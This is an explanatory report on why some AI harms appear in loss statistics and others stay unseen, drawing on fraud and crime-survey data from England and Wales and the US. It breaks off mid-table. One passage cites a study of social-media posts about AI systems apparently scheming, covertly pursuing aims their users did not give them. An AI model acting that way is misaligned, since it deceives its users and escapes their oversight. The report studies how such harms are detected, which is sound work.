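# Which AI Harms Show Up as Measurable Losses and Which Go Unseen

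## How a harm becomes a number that someone acts on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do harm in many ways, from helping fraudsters write convincing messages to turning down job applicants for bad reasons. The people who could prevent these harms mostly learn of them through numbers, such as money lost, hours of downtime, injuries and complaints. Some harms readily produce such numbers and others produce hardly any, but the harms that are easiest to count are not necessarily the most damaging. Criminologists have dealt with the same problem in crime statistics for more than half a century.

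When a thief spends money with a British customer's stolen card details, the bank almost always refunds the customer, logs the loss and passes the figure to UK Finance, the industry's trade body. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) lists 3.81 million cases of such fraud across cards, cheques and remote banking in 2025, with losses of £703.4 million. Banks stopped another £1.68 billion.

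The other case involves a job application. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 applied to teach English to students in China, and iTutorGroup's software rejected her automatically. She applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. HR Dive reports that the second application came about a day after the first and was otherwise identical. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued on behalf of her and more than 200 other rejected applicants, and iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 while denying the allegations. An applicant who doesn't think to change her birth date sees only an ordinary rejection and has no reason to suspect the software.

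The bank's refund is a *loss signal*, a countable trace of harm that reaches a *defender*. A defender is anyone who can spend to prevent a harm, such as a bank, a platform, an AI developer, a company that uses AI or a government. The harm to the rejected applicant produced no loss signal until she ran her own small experiment.

*AI misuse* is harm that a person does using an AI system. *AI failure* is harm that an AI system does by making a mistake or acting outside its permissions. Real cases can be hard to classify. If iTutorGroup set an age limit on purpose, as the EEOC alleged, the software did what its owners told it to do and the harm was misuse. If a trained model had instead picked up a bias against older people that nobody asked for, the harm would have been a failure, though the applicant could not have told the difference.

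The terms for describing unseen harm come from criminology. *Recorded crime* means offences that people report to an official body and the body enters in its statistics. The *dark figure* is the crime that occurs but never enters the official record. A *victim survey* asks a random sample of people what happened to them, whether or not they reported it. In England and Wales, interviewers spoke to 31,350 people aged 16 and over in the year to March 2026 and asked each about the previous 12 months, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026).

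Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, described a long quarrel over crime missing from official statistics. "Realists" wanted the most complete count possible of actual crime, while "institutionalists" held that crime can be validly defined only by society's organised responses to it. Biderman and Reiss concluded that which incidents a new measure selects matters more than how much unrecorded crime it reveals. Victim surveys also capture some incidents and miss others. Biderman (1967), in *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence*, attributed the main difficulties of the surveys for a US presidential commission to being a victim being a rare and usually not very salient event in a person's life.

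### The seven steps

A harm has to pass through seven steps before a defender can act on it as a number:

1. The harm leaves a countable trace.
2. Someone notices.
3. That person sees a crime or a malfunction, and not bad luck or their own mistake.
4. Someone establishes that AI played a part (*attribution*).
5. Someone reports it.
6. The body that receives the report records it and publishes a figure.
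7. The figure reaches someone who bears the loss and can spend against it.

The seven steps resemble an older sequence from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* follows an injury through "naming", when the injured person perceives it, "blaming", when it becomes a grievance, and "claiming", when it becomes a dispute. The paper treats each stage as subjective and unstable, which is a reason not to treat any of the seven steps as a simple yes or no.

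Harms that build up slowly tend to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents from three public repositories, lists dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional dysregulation as harms that rarely produce a discrete event to report. Based on how the repositories gather cases, the study infers that these harms are undercounted, but it does not measure the undercount.

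Victims may not notice a harm until long after it happens. UK Finance warns that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what happened, and its figures count a loss only once someone confirms the fraud. Many of the cases in the 2025 total therefore probably began in earlier years.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered posts on the social network X about apparent scheming, which is roughly when an AI system covertly pursues aims its user did not give it. The study cautions that less technical users may not recognise such behaviour as noteworthy. Professional developers would recognise it, but confidentiality may prevent them from sharing their transcripts. The incidents that surface are therefore likely to be dramatic ones, reported by technically literate people who like to post.

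Police face a similar attribution problem when they record crime. ONS explains that a force could count its robberies correctly but miscount those involving a knife, because the knife count depended on someone remembering to add a flag to the crime record. In 2020 the Home Office developed software that scans the free text of the records to find flags that officers missed or added in error. The flagged categories that ONS lists as published include weapons, domestic abuse, child sexual abuse and online crime, but not AI. AI would be harder to flag than a knife, which a robbery victim can often see, because the recipient of a fluent scam email cannot see what wrote it.

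The *reporting rate* is the share of incidents, or of money lost, that victims report to a named body. Crime surveys can estimate it by asking victims whom they told, but an AI failure inside a company may have no outside victim to ask. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies the dark figure to autonomous AI agents and points out that the organisation running the agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure.

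The number recorded then depends on counting rules, which differ between organisations. If an intruder breaks into a home and assaults the occupant, police in Scotland record two crimes, but police in England and Wales record one because their rules tell them to count only the most serious offence in an incident. UK Finance counts defrauded cards and accounts, so a fraud on two cards belonging to one person counts as two cases. It does not count attempts that the bank blocks.

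The last step, acting on the number, depends on who pays. The law protects victims of unauthorised fraud, as UK Finance (2026) notes in the press release for its report, so the bank takes the loss, and it also has the means to prevent the next one. UK Finance complains that banks are the only sector that must reimburse customers, although 66% of cases in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money begin online. UK Finance represents the banks and wants technology companies to share the bill, but its point about incentives holds regardless, because a platform can host a scam without bearing the loss.

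Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a harm has cost a company anything. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that companies disclose in their US securities filings. Where a filing left out the relevant risk, the study could not determine whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

### The visible share

Write $p_1$ to $p_7$ for the probabilities of passing the seven steps, each conditional on having passed all the steps before it. The share of harms that ends up as a number in front of a defender, the visible share $V$, is their product:

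$$V = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6 \times p_7$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It does not require the steps to be independent, but each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose that half of all harms are large and half small, and that victims notice and report every large one but neither notice nor would report any small one. Multiplying the half of victims who notice by the half who would report gives a quarter, but the true share reported is a half, because every victim who notices also reports.

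Here is a worked example for 10,000 harms in which AI played a part. Every probability in it is invented.

| Step | Invented probability | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a trace | 1 | 10,000 |
| Noticed | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| Recognised as a crime or malfunction | 0.8 | 7,200 |
| Attributed to AI | 0.1 | 720 |
| Reported | 0.14 | about 101 |
| Recorded and published | 1 | about 101 |
| Reaches a defender | 1 | about 101 |

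About 1% of the harms get through every step, even though three of the steps are perfect and two more are good. If every victim noticed what happened, the count would rise from 101 to 112, and if every victim also recognised it as a harm, to 140. A campaign that doubled reporting would double the count, but only to about 2% of the harms. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so with attribution at 0.1, improving the other steps can't reveal more than 10% of the harms. With attribution at 0.001, the limit would be 10 harms out of 10,000.

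A harm that isn't recorded as an *AI* harm can still be counted as something else, so the visible share depends on which defender is looking. In the example, 6,480 victims recognise a crime or malfunction without learning that AI was involved. If they report at the same rate of 0.14, about 907 more cases enter the statistics under ordinary headings such as card fraud. The missing label may matter little to a bank that refunds the money either way, because it sees the loss and can act on it. But an AI developer deciding whether a safeguard is worth building sees 101 cases, while the bank sees about 1,008.

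Analysts run the same arithmetic backwards to get the *multiplier*, the number by which they scale up reported losses to estimate true ones. Going from 101 back to 10,000 takes a multiplier of about 99. If the real attribution rate were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the multiplier would have to be about 198. For sums of money, the multiplier depends on the share of money reported, which will differ from the share of incidents reported if people report large losses more often.

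Changes over time are even harder to interpret. A rising count in an *incident database*, a public catalogue of AI harms compiled mostly from news reports, does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a raw count combines three things: *exposure* ($E$), the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened, which is the denominator of a rate; the number of harms per occasion ($h$); and how readily people observe and report incidents ($V$). The count is roughly $E \times h \times V$, so it can double because twice as many people use the system, even if $h$ and $V$ stay the same.

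A harm can be both common and expensive and still go mostly unseen. In another invented example, harm A happens 1,000 times at £200 each, with a visible share of 0.9, so defenders see £180,000 of a £200,000 loss. Harm B happens 100,000 times at £200 each, with a visible share of 0.001. It costs £20 million, a hundred times as much as A, but defenders see only £20,000. If they budget in proportion to the losses they see, they will spend nine times as much on A as on B.

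The later sections examine which step fails first for fraud, hacking, system failures and harms that leave no financial record. The order matters because fixing a later step does nothing for harms that have already dropped out. For example, a victim survey can pick up fraud that victims noticed but never reported, but not fraud they never noticed, because the interviewer has only the victim's account.

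Hiring software provides a real example of the process breaking down at the noticing step. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 3.4 million people who sent 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings, all screened by one vendor's tool. The researchers applied the EEOC's four-fifths rule, which flags a position when the tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-recommended group. Of the applicants, 26% of Black people and 15% of Asian people had applied to positions that the rule flagged for their own group. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian candidates at the same rate as the most-recommended group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced, about 1% of all applications in the study. The rule tests for disparity between groups but cannot identify which individuals deserved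 to advance.

The vendor's records contained evidence of the disparity, but a rejected applicant sees one rejection and has nothing to compare it with. Even someone with all the records could have missed it. When the researchers pooled the vendor's recommendations across every position, they found no adverse impact, because a tool that favours a group for warehouse jobs and passes it over for finance jobs can look fair on average. The disparity appeared only when they checked each position separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which reports these findings, describes its dataset as the first to follow real algorithmic outcomes for the same applicant across several employers, and argues that hiring algorithms will stay opaque without independent research of this kind.

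## What crime surveys reveal about unreported fraud and cybercrime

England and Wales measures fraud both by interviewing people at home and by collecting reports. Comparing the two counts gives a rare view of how much goes unrecorded. From the interviews, ONS estimated that people experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, while victims reported 348,944 directly to Report Fraud, the national fraud and cybercrime service run by the City of London Police. ONS also estimated 817,000 incidents of computer misuse, which means hacking and malicious software, and Report Fraud recorded 62,241.

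Both ratios are about 13 to 1. The share of fraud victims who don't report is probably lower than the 12 in 13 this ratio implies, and the share of computer misuse victims who don't report is probably higher.

### How the survey works

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which began in 1982, is based on interviews. ONS samples from a national list of postal addresses, and an interviewer visits each selected address and picks one person aged 16 or over at random. Nobody else in the household can answer instead. The interviewer asks about the 12 months before the month of the interview and can record details of up to six incidents. Trained coders use the answers to decide whether a crime took place and which one. An event can therefore count even if the respondent didn't recognise it as a crime, but they must have noticed it.

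ONS scales the results of roughly 31,000 interviews a year up to about 48.7 million people aged 16 and over, so each respondent represents about 1,550 people. Ignoring ONS's weights, the estimate of 817,000 computer misuse incidents is based on something like 525 incidents that respondents described, and the estimate of 4.5 million frauds is based on about 2,900.

When someone experiences the same crime repeatedly, ONS counts the incidents only up to a limit, five for most offences. Without the limit, a few people with very many incidents could swing the national total from year to year.

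The survey leaves out businesses, public bodies, tourists and anyone living in a care home, student hall or prison. It also depends on people agreeing to take part, and 48% of those selected did so in the latest full survey year, compared with 64% in the year before the pandemic. ONS weights the answers to match the population and has concluded that the lower response did not make the sample unrepresentative.

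### Why 13 to 1 is not like for like

Report Fraud accepts reports from businesses and charities, which the survey excludes. Removing them from the record would widen the gap. The survey and the record also cover different periods. People interviewed between July 2025 and June 2026 described crimes from July 2024 to May 2026, a window centred on June 2025. ONS advises comparing the survey with recorded crime for a year that ended six months earlier. Direct fraud reports were 15% higher than a year before, so using the later record makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

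Other differences have the opposite effect. Report Fraud classifies each victim's report as either a crime or an incident, and only crimes enter the count, so some people who did report are missing from the 348,944.

A more direct approach is to ask victims whether they reported the incident. On that basis, ONS estimates that about 13% of fraud incidents and 4% of computer misuse incidents were reported to Report Fraud in the year to March 2026.

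| | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Survey estimate, year to June 2026 | 4.5 million | 817,000 |
| Recorded from direct reports, same year | 348,944 | 62,241 |
| Incidents per recorded offence | about 13 | about 13 |
| Share that victims said they reported, year to March 2026 | 13% | 4% |
| Incidents per report, from that share | about 8 | about 25 |

If victims reported 13% of the 4.5 million frauds, there would be 585,000 reports, far more than the record contains. Some of the missing reports may have been recorded as incidents instead of crimes, and some victims may have misremembered whom they told. For computer misuse, 4% of 817,000 incidents is about 33,000 reports, half of what Report Fraud recorded. Reports from businesses could explain part of the excess. But the 4% represents only about 21 reports among the 525 or so incidents in the interviews, so chance alone could put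 the figure out by a third or more.

These rates vary between estimates. An earlier one, the Office for Statistics Regulation's April 2025 *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*, gave reporting rates of one in seven for fraud and one in fifteen for computer misuse. Both are well below the 42% that victims reported to the police for theft, violence and the other offences that the survey and the police both cover.

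Direct reports are only one part of the official record. ONS adds 405,990 fraud offences from Cifas, a non-profit service through which companies share information about fraud, and about 1 million reports from UK Finance. The three sources total about 1.75 million, which gives a ratio of 2.6 to 1. But the total may count some frauds two or three times, because a victim can report a fraud to the police while the bank reports it to both industry bodies.

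Banks know of far more fraud than they pass on to the police. The survey's 2.8 million bank and credit account frauds fall well short of the 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud that UK Finance counted for 2025, though UK Finance covers the whole United Kingdom and counts by card and account. Even so, the banks that pay the refunds probably have records of most bank fraud that is missing from police records.

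### When the two counts disagree

The share of incidents that victims report changes over time, so reports can fall while the survey estimate rises, or the reverse. Both happened in the year to March 2025. ONS found that computer misuse fell by 32% in the survey while reports of it to Action Fraud, Report Fraud's predecessor, rose by 36%, mainly because more people reported hacked email and social media accounts. Fraud rose by 31% in the survey while reports to Action Fraud fell by 4%.

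| Period | Offence | Survey | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2023 | Fraud | −13% | Action Fraud −4%, UK Finance +22% |
| Year to March 2025 | Fraud | +31% | Action Fraud −4%, UK Finance −2% |
| Year to March 2025 | Computer misuse | −32% | Action Fraud +36% |
| Year to June 2026 | Fraud | +11% | Report Fraud +15%, UK Finance +79% |
| Year to June 2026 | Computer misuse | +23% | Report Fraud +9% |

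Much of the change in recorded fraud comes from how organisations collect reports. ONS attributes the 79% rise in UK Finance reports mainly to closer engagement with its members. According to Which?'s *Fraud falls 13% but remains most dominant crime*, the 22% rise in 2023 also came from existing members reporting more. The Office for Statistics Regulation attributes a substantial increase between 2022 and 2024 to UK Finance's drive to share more intelligence with the police, and considers a real rise in fraud an unlikely explanation.

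Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025, and the switch changed which reports count as recorded crimes. Cifas used to pass on only some of its members' reports, and the police kept them as intelligence. According to ONS, the police now record these reports as crimes if they meet the official rules, and plan to cancel any that duplicate a victim's own report. Recording more reports raises the total number of recorded frauds and cancelling duplicates lowers it, so the total could change a good deal even if the amount of fraud doesn't.

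Ordinary crime figures have the same weakness. Recorded robberies of business property rose by 67% in the year to June 2026 after the Home Office clarified that a thief who threatens a shop worker has committed robbery. For most offences, though, an inspectorate checks what share of reported crimes the police record, and it found that the share rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 94.8% in 2025. But the Office for Statistics Regulation points out that inspectors have never examined how police record fraud or computer misuse, and in December 2025 they had no plans to start.

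How fraud gets reported also distorts the mix of offences in the official record. Bank and credit account fraud made up 57% of all fraud in the survey for the year to March 2025. The roughly equivalent category made up only about 8% of frauds reported to Action Fraud, presumably because victims of bank fraud tell their bank. Industry reports have the opposite effect. They supply about three-quarters of recorded fraud, and nearly all of them concern cheques, cards and online accounts. Bank fraud's share of the official record therefore depends mostly on how many reports the industry bodies send.

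New kinds of fraud can end up counted only as "other fraud". The rules that the Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed listed 62 types of fraud, and victims using Action Fraud's online form had to choose among them. "Other fraud" was still the most common label in the 13 months to March 2025, with 25% of recorded offences. A 2022 study by Correia, which the regulator cites, found that the most common offence in this category was courier fraud, in which someone phones the victim posing as a police officer or bank official, and the rules had no code for it. A technique can therefore be common among the reports without appearing in any published figure, and the same would be true of a fraud that depends on AI.

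### Why victims don't report

Most frauds cost the victim little or nothing in the end. ONS estimated that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, of which about 3 million involved a loss. In 70% of those the victim lost less than £250, and in 70% the victim got all of the money back. Full refunds were more common for bank and credit account fraud (85%) than for consumer and retail fraud, such as goods that never arrive (48%). In 40% of all frauds, the victims said it had not affected them at all.

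Fraud victims who get a full refund have little to gain from reporting the crime to the police, though their bank still has a record of the loss. Victims of fraud outside the banking system get their money back less often, so they have more reason to complain, but there may be no institution obliged to take their complaints.

These figures describe all fraud victims, not just those who didn't report the crime, so they can suggest but not establish why people don't report. For *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting*, Carr, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) surveyed 204 adults in Canada in January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. At first, 50% identified as victims of cybercrime. After reading specific examples, 91% said they had experienced at least one incident.

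The jump from 50% to 91% probably overstates people's failure to recognise harm, the third step in the sequence from harm to number. The most common incident was a data breach, which 113 people had experienced, and a customer whose details leak from a company's database may reasonably regard the company as the victim. Many people also had more than one incident to remember, and a list of examples helps people remember as well as redefining the crime. Even so, asking people whether they have been a victim of cybercrime will produce a very different answer from describing events and letting coders classify them, as the Crime Survey does.

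The 204 people described 411 incidents and had reported 127 of them, or 31%. They reported 52% of cases of unauthorised access to an account, 46% of frauds and 27% of data breaches. Carr and colleagues define reporting as a formal submission to an official authority, but their results include reports to banks and the companies involved, so the 31% is better read as the share reported to any organisation. The share reported to official bodies is far lower, and the study cites 4.6% for cybercrimes reported to a government authority in Canada in 2022.

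People who reported a fraud mostly went to a financial institution (62%) and seldom to the police (14%). Only 50 respondents had experienced fraud, and fewer than half of those had reported it, so the 14% may represent about three people. Police Professional's *People more worried about being victims of online fraud than other crimes* describes a larger British survey by the consultancy Crest Advisory, in which 41% of victims contacted their bank, 32% the police and 29% Action Fraud. Only 29% of people knew how to report online fraud.

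Among the Canadians who had not reported, the most common reason was that the incident was not serious enough (24%), followed by not knowing where to report it (22%) and thinking it would not help (20%). Another 19% had dealt with it themselves. Only 3% cited embarrassment, which seems low given the older research that the study reviews, which describes a stereotype of fraud victims as "greedy or gullible". The mix of offences may explain the low figure, since victims of a data breach have little reason to feel foolish. In the Crime Survey, victims mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13% of frauds but only 5% of hacking incidents. People who are ashamed may also be reluctant to give that as their reason.

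Victims outside Canada and Britain are also unsure where to report fraud. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), a study of card-fraud victims, lists the shop, the bank, the card company, the police and consumer bodies as places a victim might turn to, and cites research in Pakistan in which 49% of mobile-fraud victims told none of them. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) covered 12 countries and found that on average 37% of a country's scam victims had not reported the scam to anyone, with 50% in Slovakia and 54% in South Korea. People in poorer countries more often wanted to report but did not know how, and the correlation between national income per head and the share giving that answer was −0.82. Official records are therefore probably least complete in the countries with the fewest surveys to correct them.

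A better form might help people who start a report include more of the relevant details. Carr and colleagues had 24 people report two invented scams, one through a copy of the Canadian police's online form and one through an AI chatbot that asked follow-up questions. The chatbot reports contained 84% of the relevant details, compared with 75% for the form. Everyone in the experiment had to report, so it didn't test whether a chatbot would lead more people to do so.

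### Who reports, and what

People are more likely to report more serious incidents. In the Canadian survey, people rated how much money and time they lost to their most significant incident and how much distress it caused. Each extra point on the average of the three ratings multiplied the odds of reporting by 2.59. When the researchers separated the ratings, only the time and effort spent on dealing with the incident still predicted reporting. The amount of money may not have predicted it because the sample was small and the three ratings tend to rise together. If the result holds in larger samples, a loss that a bank refunds in one phone call could go unreported even when it is large.

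The evidence on who reports is less consistent. Women in the Canadian sample were nearly twice as likely to report as men. Earlier Dutch research by van de Weijer and colleagues found that men reported cybercrime more often, while women were more likely to report traditional crimes. Carr and colleagues suggest changing habits or cultural differences as explanations, but the samples also differ, since people on Prolific are more comfortable online than the general population. The odds of reporting were also 49% higher for each step up the technical skill scale. If this pattern holds generally, reports to the authorities under-represent people who are less confident with technology, who may also be less able to spot a fraud.

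Other research reviewed in the Canadian study finds that victims often report because they want justice or want to protect other people, while employees who report suspicious emails do so mainly to protect colleagues and their organisation. An employee usually has an obvious person to tell, but a member of the public may go from agency to agency. Cross found that victims become less willing to report when agencies keep redirecting them.

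An incident that an employee reports to the company may not reach the authorities. The Office for Statistics Regulation calls fraud against businesses the key gap in the official statistics, because the Crime Survey cannot cover it and most direct reports come from individuals. Data from Cifas and UK Finance cover only their members. Cifas members file a case only when the evidence meets a standard of proof, and how strictly they apply that standard depends partly on their appetite for risk. According to the ONS user guide, even large corporations will report directly when they want a formal police record.

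Separate business surveys suggest how much the record leaves out. ONS cites a 2024 Home Office survey in which 27% of businesses with employees had experienced fraud in the previous year. In that survey, 11% had received fake invoices and 7% had fallen for messages asking them to change the bank details for a payment. ONS also cites the government's latest survey of cyber security breaches, which found that 19% of businesses and 14% of charities had experienced cybercrime within a year. These surveys count victims, not incidents, so their figures can't simply be added to the 4.5 million.

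### What the survey misses

ONS acknowledges that the Crime Survey captures common, less harmful frauds well and serious ones less reliably. About 1% of the 3 million frauds with a loss in the year to March 2025 cost the victim £10,000 or more. That is 30,000 cases in the population but only about 19 in the interviews, so a few more or fewer by chance would considerably change the estimate of total losses. The 30,000 frauds cost victims at least £300 million in total, while the 2.1 million frauds with losses under £250 cost at most £525 million. A count of incidents gives the smaller frauds 70 times the weight of the larger ones, even though they cost less than twice as much in total. Estimating losses requires other methods, many of which rely on American data, and the next section covers them.

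The survey can permanently miss frauds that victims recognise late, because by then the payments may fall outside the 12 months the interviewer asks about.

Victims who know they were defrauded may still prefer not to talk about it. ONS warns that face-to-face interviews underestimate domestic violence because people will not disclose it to an interviewer, so respondents answer those questions privately on a tablet. Interviewers ask the fraud questions aloud. If shame keeps some fraud victims from going to the police, it may also keep some from telling an interviewer, though neither series shows how many. A question about AI would be even harder to answer, because many victims have no idea whether their fraudster used it.

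Leaving care home residents out of the survey probably has little effect on the national estimate because they are a small part of the population, but it means the survey can't show whether fraudsters target them.

### Did online crime hide behind the fall in crime?

The survey did not include questions on fraud and computer misuse until October 2015. Among the crimes it already covered, ONS puts theft 77% below its 1995 peak, criminal damage 81% below and violence 79% below. *Fraud*, by the consultancy Select Statistics, gives the first estimates for the new categories as 3.8 million frauds and 2 million computer misuse offences in the year to March 2016. Including them nearly doubled the survey's total, which was 6.3 million incidents without them.

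The survey has no estimates of fraud from the 1990s, so it can't directly show whether crime fell or only moved to offences that nobody was counting. In 1995 it estimated 19.5 million offences, made up of 11.6 million thefts, 3.4 million incidents of criminal damage and 4.5 million of violence. In the year to June 2026 the headline total was 9.7 million, including fraud and computer misuse. The total therefore halved even if there was no fraud or hacking in 1995, and any that did occur would make the fall larger.

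The combined number of fraud and computer misuse incidents has not grown much since ONS began to measure them. Between the year to March 2017 and the year to June 2026, fraud rose from 3.4 million incidents to 4.5 million while computer misuse fell from 1.8 million to 817,000, taking the combined number from 5.2 million to 5.3 million. All other offences in the headline total fell from about 6 million to 4.4 million. Criminals commit only about half of fraud with the help of computers or networks, according to *Fraud*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Dan Jarvis (2025).

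Sceptics of the fall in crime were still right that the old series did not measure fraud, and the bound above applies only to the number of incidents against people living in households. An emptied savings account counts the same as a stolen bicycle, and frauds against companies aren't counted. Because the survey leaves out crimes against organisations, the Office for Statistics Regulation objects to the popular claim that fraud is 40% of all crime, which the government has repeated in its Fraud Strategy. Fraud was 44% of the crime that the survey measured in the year to June 2025. Its share of all crime could be higher or lower, because nobody has a comparable count of offences against businesses, public bodies and the state.

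## Estimating true losses from reported ones

To estimate what fraud costs in total, analysts usually apply a multiplier to the losses that victims report:

$$\text{true loss} = \frac{\text{reported loss}}{\text{share of the money that victims report}}$$

The multiplier is one divided by that share. Anyone can look up the reported loss, so most of the uncertainty comes from the share.

### The $148 billion estimate

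The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) applies this formula to the United States. It starts from the $20.877 billion in 2025 losses that victims reported to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's website for reporting online crime. In a 2017 government survey, 14% of fraud victims said they had told the police, so the report multiplies the IC3 figure by about 7.1 (1 divided by 0.14) to get $148.2 billion. The same calculation raises the $893 million that IC3 recorded as AI-related to $6.3 billion.

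The 14% figure is the share of victims who report, but the formula requires the share of losses that are reported. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges this, and also that people who lose more may report more often. It says no national estimate of the difference exists, and it treats its result as a minimum.

Suppose 990 people lose £200 each and 5% of them report it, while 10 people lose £50,000 each and half of them report it.

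| | Victims | True loss | Share who report | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | 990 | £198,000 | 5% | £9,900 |
| Large losses | 10 | £500,000 | 50% | £250,000 |
| All | 1,000 | £698,000 | 5.45% | £259,900 |

These victims report 37% of the money they lose, so the correct multiplier is about 2.7. Only 5.45% of them report anything, and a multiplier based on that share would be about 18. Applying it to the reported £259,900 gives about £4.8 million, nearly seven times the true loss.

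The size of the error follows a simple rule. If $N$ victims lose $L$ in total, and $n$ of them report losses of $R$ in total, then scaling by the share of victims gives $R \times N/n$, and

$$\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{true loss}} = \frac{R/n}{L/N}$$

The right-hand side is the average reported loss divided by the average loss of all victims. In the example it is £4,769 divided by £698, or 6.8. Using the share of victims therefore introduces little error only if the people who report lost about as much, on average, as those who don't.

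In the 2017 survey, fraud victims who told the police had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for those who didn't (Morgan 2021, *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*). Those who told the police were 14% of victims but accounted for $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion lost, or 45%. Total losses were therefore about 2.2 times reported losses. Applying that multiplier to the IC3 total gives about $47 billion, instead of the $148 billion that results from assuming only 14% of losses were reported.

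The 45% is imprecise. About 51,200 adults answered the survey, and 1.25% of them, roughly 640 people, were victims. About 90 of those victims had told the police. If the errors in the two amounts are independent, the published standard errors imply that the share of money could be anywhere from about 27% to 62%, and the multiplier from 1.6 to 3.7. Even 3.7 is about half of 7.1.

Neither the 14% nor the 45% fits IC3 well, though. The survey grouped IC3 with federal consumer agencies rather than the police, and only 10.2% of victims had contacted any of those agencies. Even fewer will have contacted IC3, which is a reason to use a higher multiplier. The survey also left out businesses, although IC3's total includes $3.0 billion from email scams that trick companies and individuals into redirecting payments. It found so few victims of investment fraud that Morgan omitted them from the tables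 on reporting and losses, so there is no usable reporting rate for IC3's largest category, which makes up 41% of the money reported.

Australian data better support a high multiplier. Australia's competition regulator compares the losses reported to its Scamwatch service with data from banks, payment platforms and national surveys. According to the Consumer Federation of America, Scamwatch captures less than 13% of the money lost, a multiplier of about 8. This figure is a share of money, so it avoids the mistake in the American calculation. But it describes only Scamwatch, and IC3 may capture a larger or smaller share of American losses.

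### What the US reporting rates count

Other surveys give very different reporting rates, mainly because they ask different people about different kinds of report.

The lowest reporting rate comes from Keith Anderson, an economist who analysed surveys for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He found that 2.6% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government agency (cited in FTC, 2025). Most of these frauds were small, with a median loss of $100 in the 2017 survey. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance surveyed 2,500 American adults in 2025 and found that about 10% of scam victims had told law enforcement, while 82% had told a payment service and 74% the platform where the scam took place. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 26% of adults who had lost money to an online scam or attack had contacted law enforcement.

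| Rate | Who counts as a victim | Who received the report | Multiplier | $20.9 billion scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (Keith Anderson) | People hit by mass-market fraud, mostly for small sums | A government agency | 38 | about $800 billion |
| About 10% (Global Anti-Scam Alliance) | Scam victims, online or offline | Law enforcement | 10 | $209 billion |
| 14% (Morgan) | Adults who lost money to fraud within a year and did not get it back | Police | 7.1 | $148 billion |
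| 26% (Pew) | Adults who lost money to an online scam or attack | Law enforcement | 3.8 | $80 billion |

None of these rates is the share of lost money that is reported to IC3, so none of the figures in the last column is a sound estimate. They vary widely depending on which rate an analyst picks. The Consumer Federation chose 14% partly because other studies implied even higher multipliers, and called the choice conservative. That rate gives a lower estimate than 2.6% would, but a higher one than Pew's 26% or the 45% of money in Morgan's tables.

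The number of victims depends on definitions too. Morgan counted 3.9 million under the loosest of five definitions and 1.9 million under the strictest. A 2024 survey by IPX1031, a property-exchange company, found that 30% of Americans had fallen victim within a year, 24 times the 1.25% in Morgan's main estimate. The Consumer Federation of America uses the IPX1031 survey as independent support for its own estimate of $119 billion in losses for 2024. It multiplies 30% of 267 million adults by an average loss of $1,600 and gets about $128 billion. But the government survey put the total for 2017 at $3.2 billion. Some of that gap must come from growth in fraud since 2017, and much of it probably comes from differences in what each survey counted as fraud. Because the totals vary so much, agreement between any two of them is weak evidence that either is right.

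Reporting also varies by type of fraud. In the 2017 survey, 37% of victims of relationship fraud, such as fake romances, told the police, compared with 10% of people who paid for goods or services that never arrived or turned out to be a scam. The relationship fraud victims who told the police accounted for 71% of the money lost to that type of fraud, so total losses were about 1.4 times the losses of those who reported. Applying that multiplier to the $929 million of romance and similar losses reported to IC3 would give about $1.3 billion, while the Consumer Federation's single multiplier gives $6.6 billion.

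The Consumer Federation also argues that shame makes romance victims less likely to report. The survey suggests the opposite, but only about 33 of its respondents had experienced relationship fraud, and shame can also affect what people say in interviews.

### The Federal Trade Commission's range

The FTC uses different reporting rates for losses of different sizes and publishes a range of estimates. It estimates that Americans aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024. They reported losing about $2.4 billion.

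The rates come from a 2020 study by the economist Devesh Raval of nine companies that the FTC had pursued in law enforcement cases. Raval checked which of the affected customers had complained to the FTC or the organisations that share complaints with it. He found that 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. The customers' names came from case records, so the method doesn't rely on people remembering or recognising a fraud. However, the FTC searches complaints to find companies to investigate, so the companies it pursues may attract more complaints than most.

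The notes to the FTC report make it possible to follow the calculation for all ages:

| Size of loss | Reported | Upper estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
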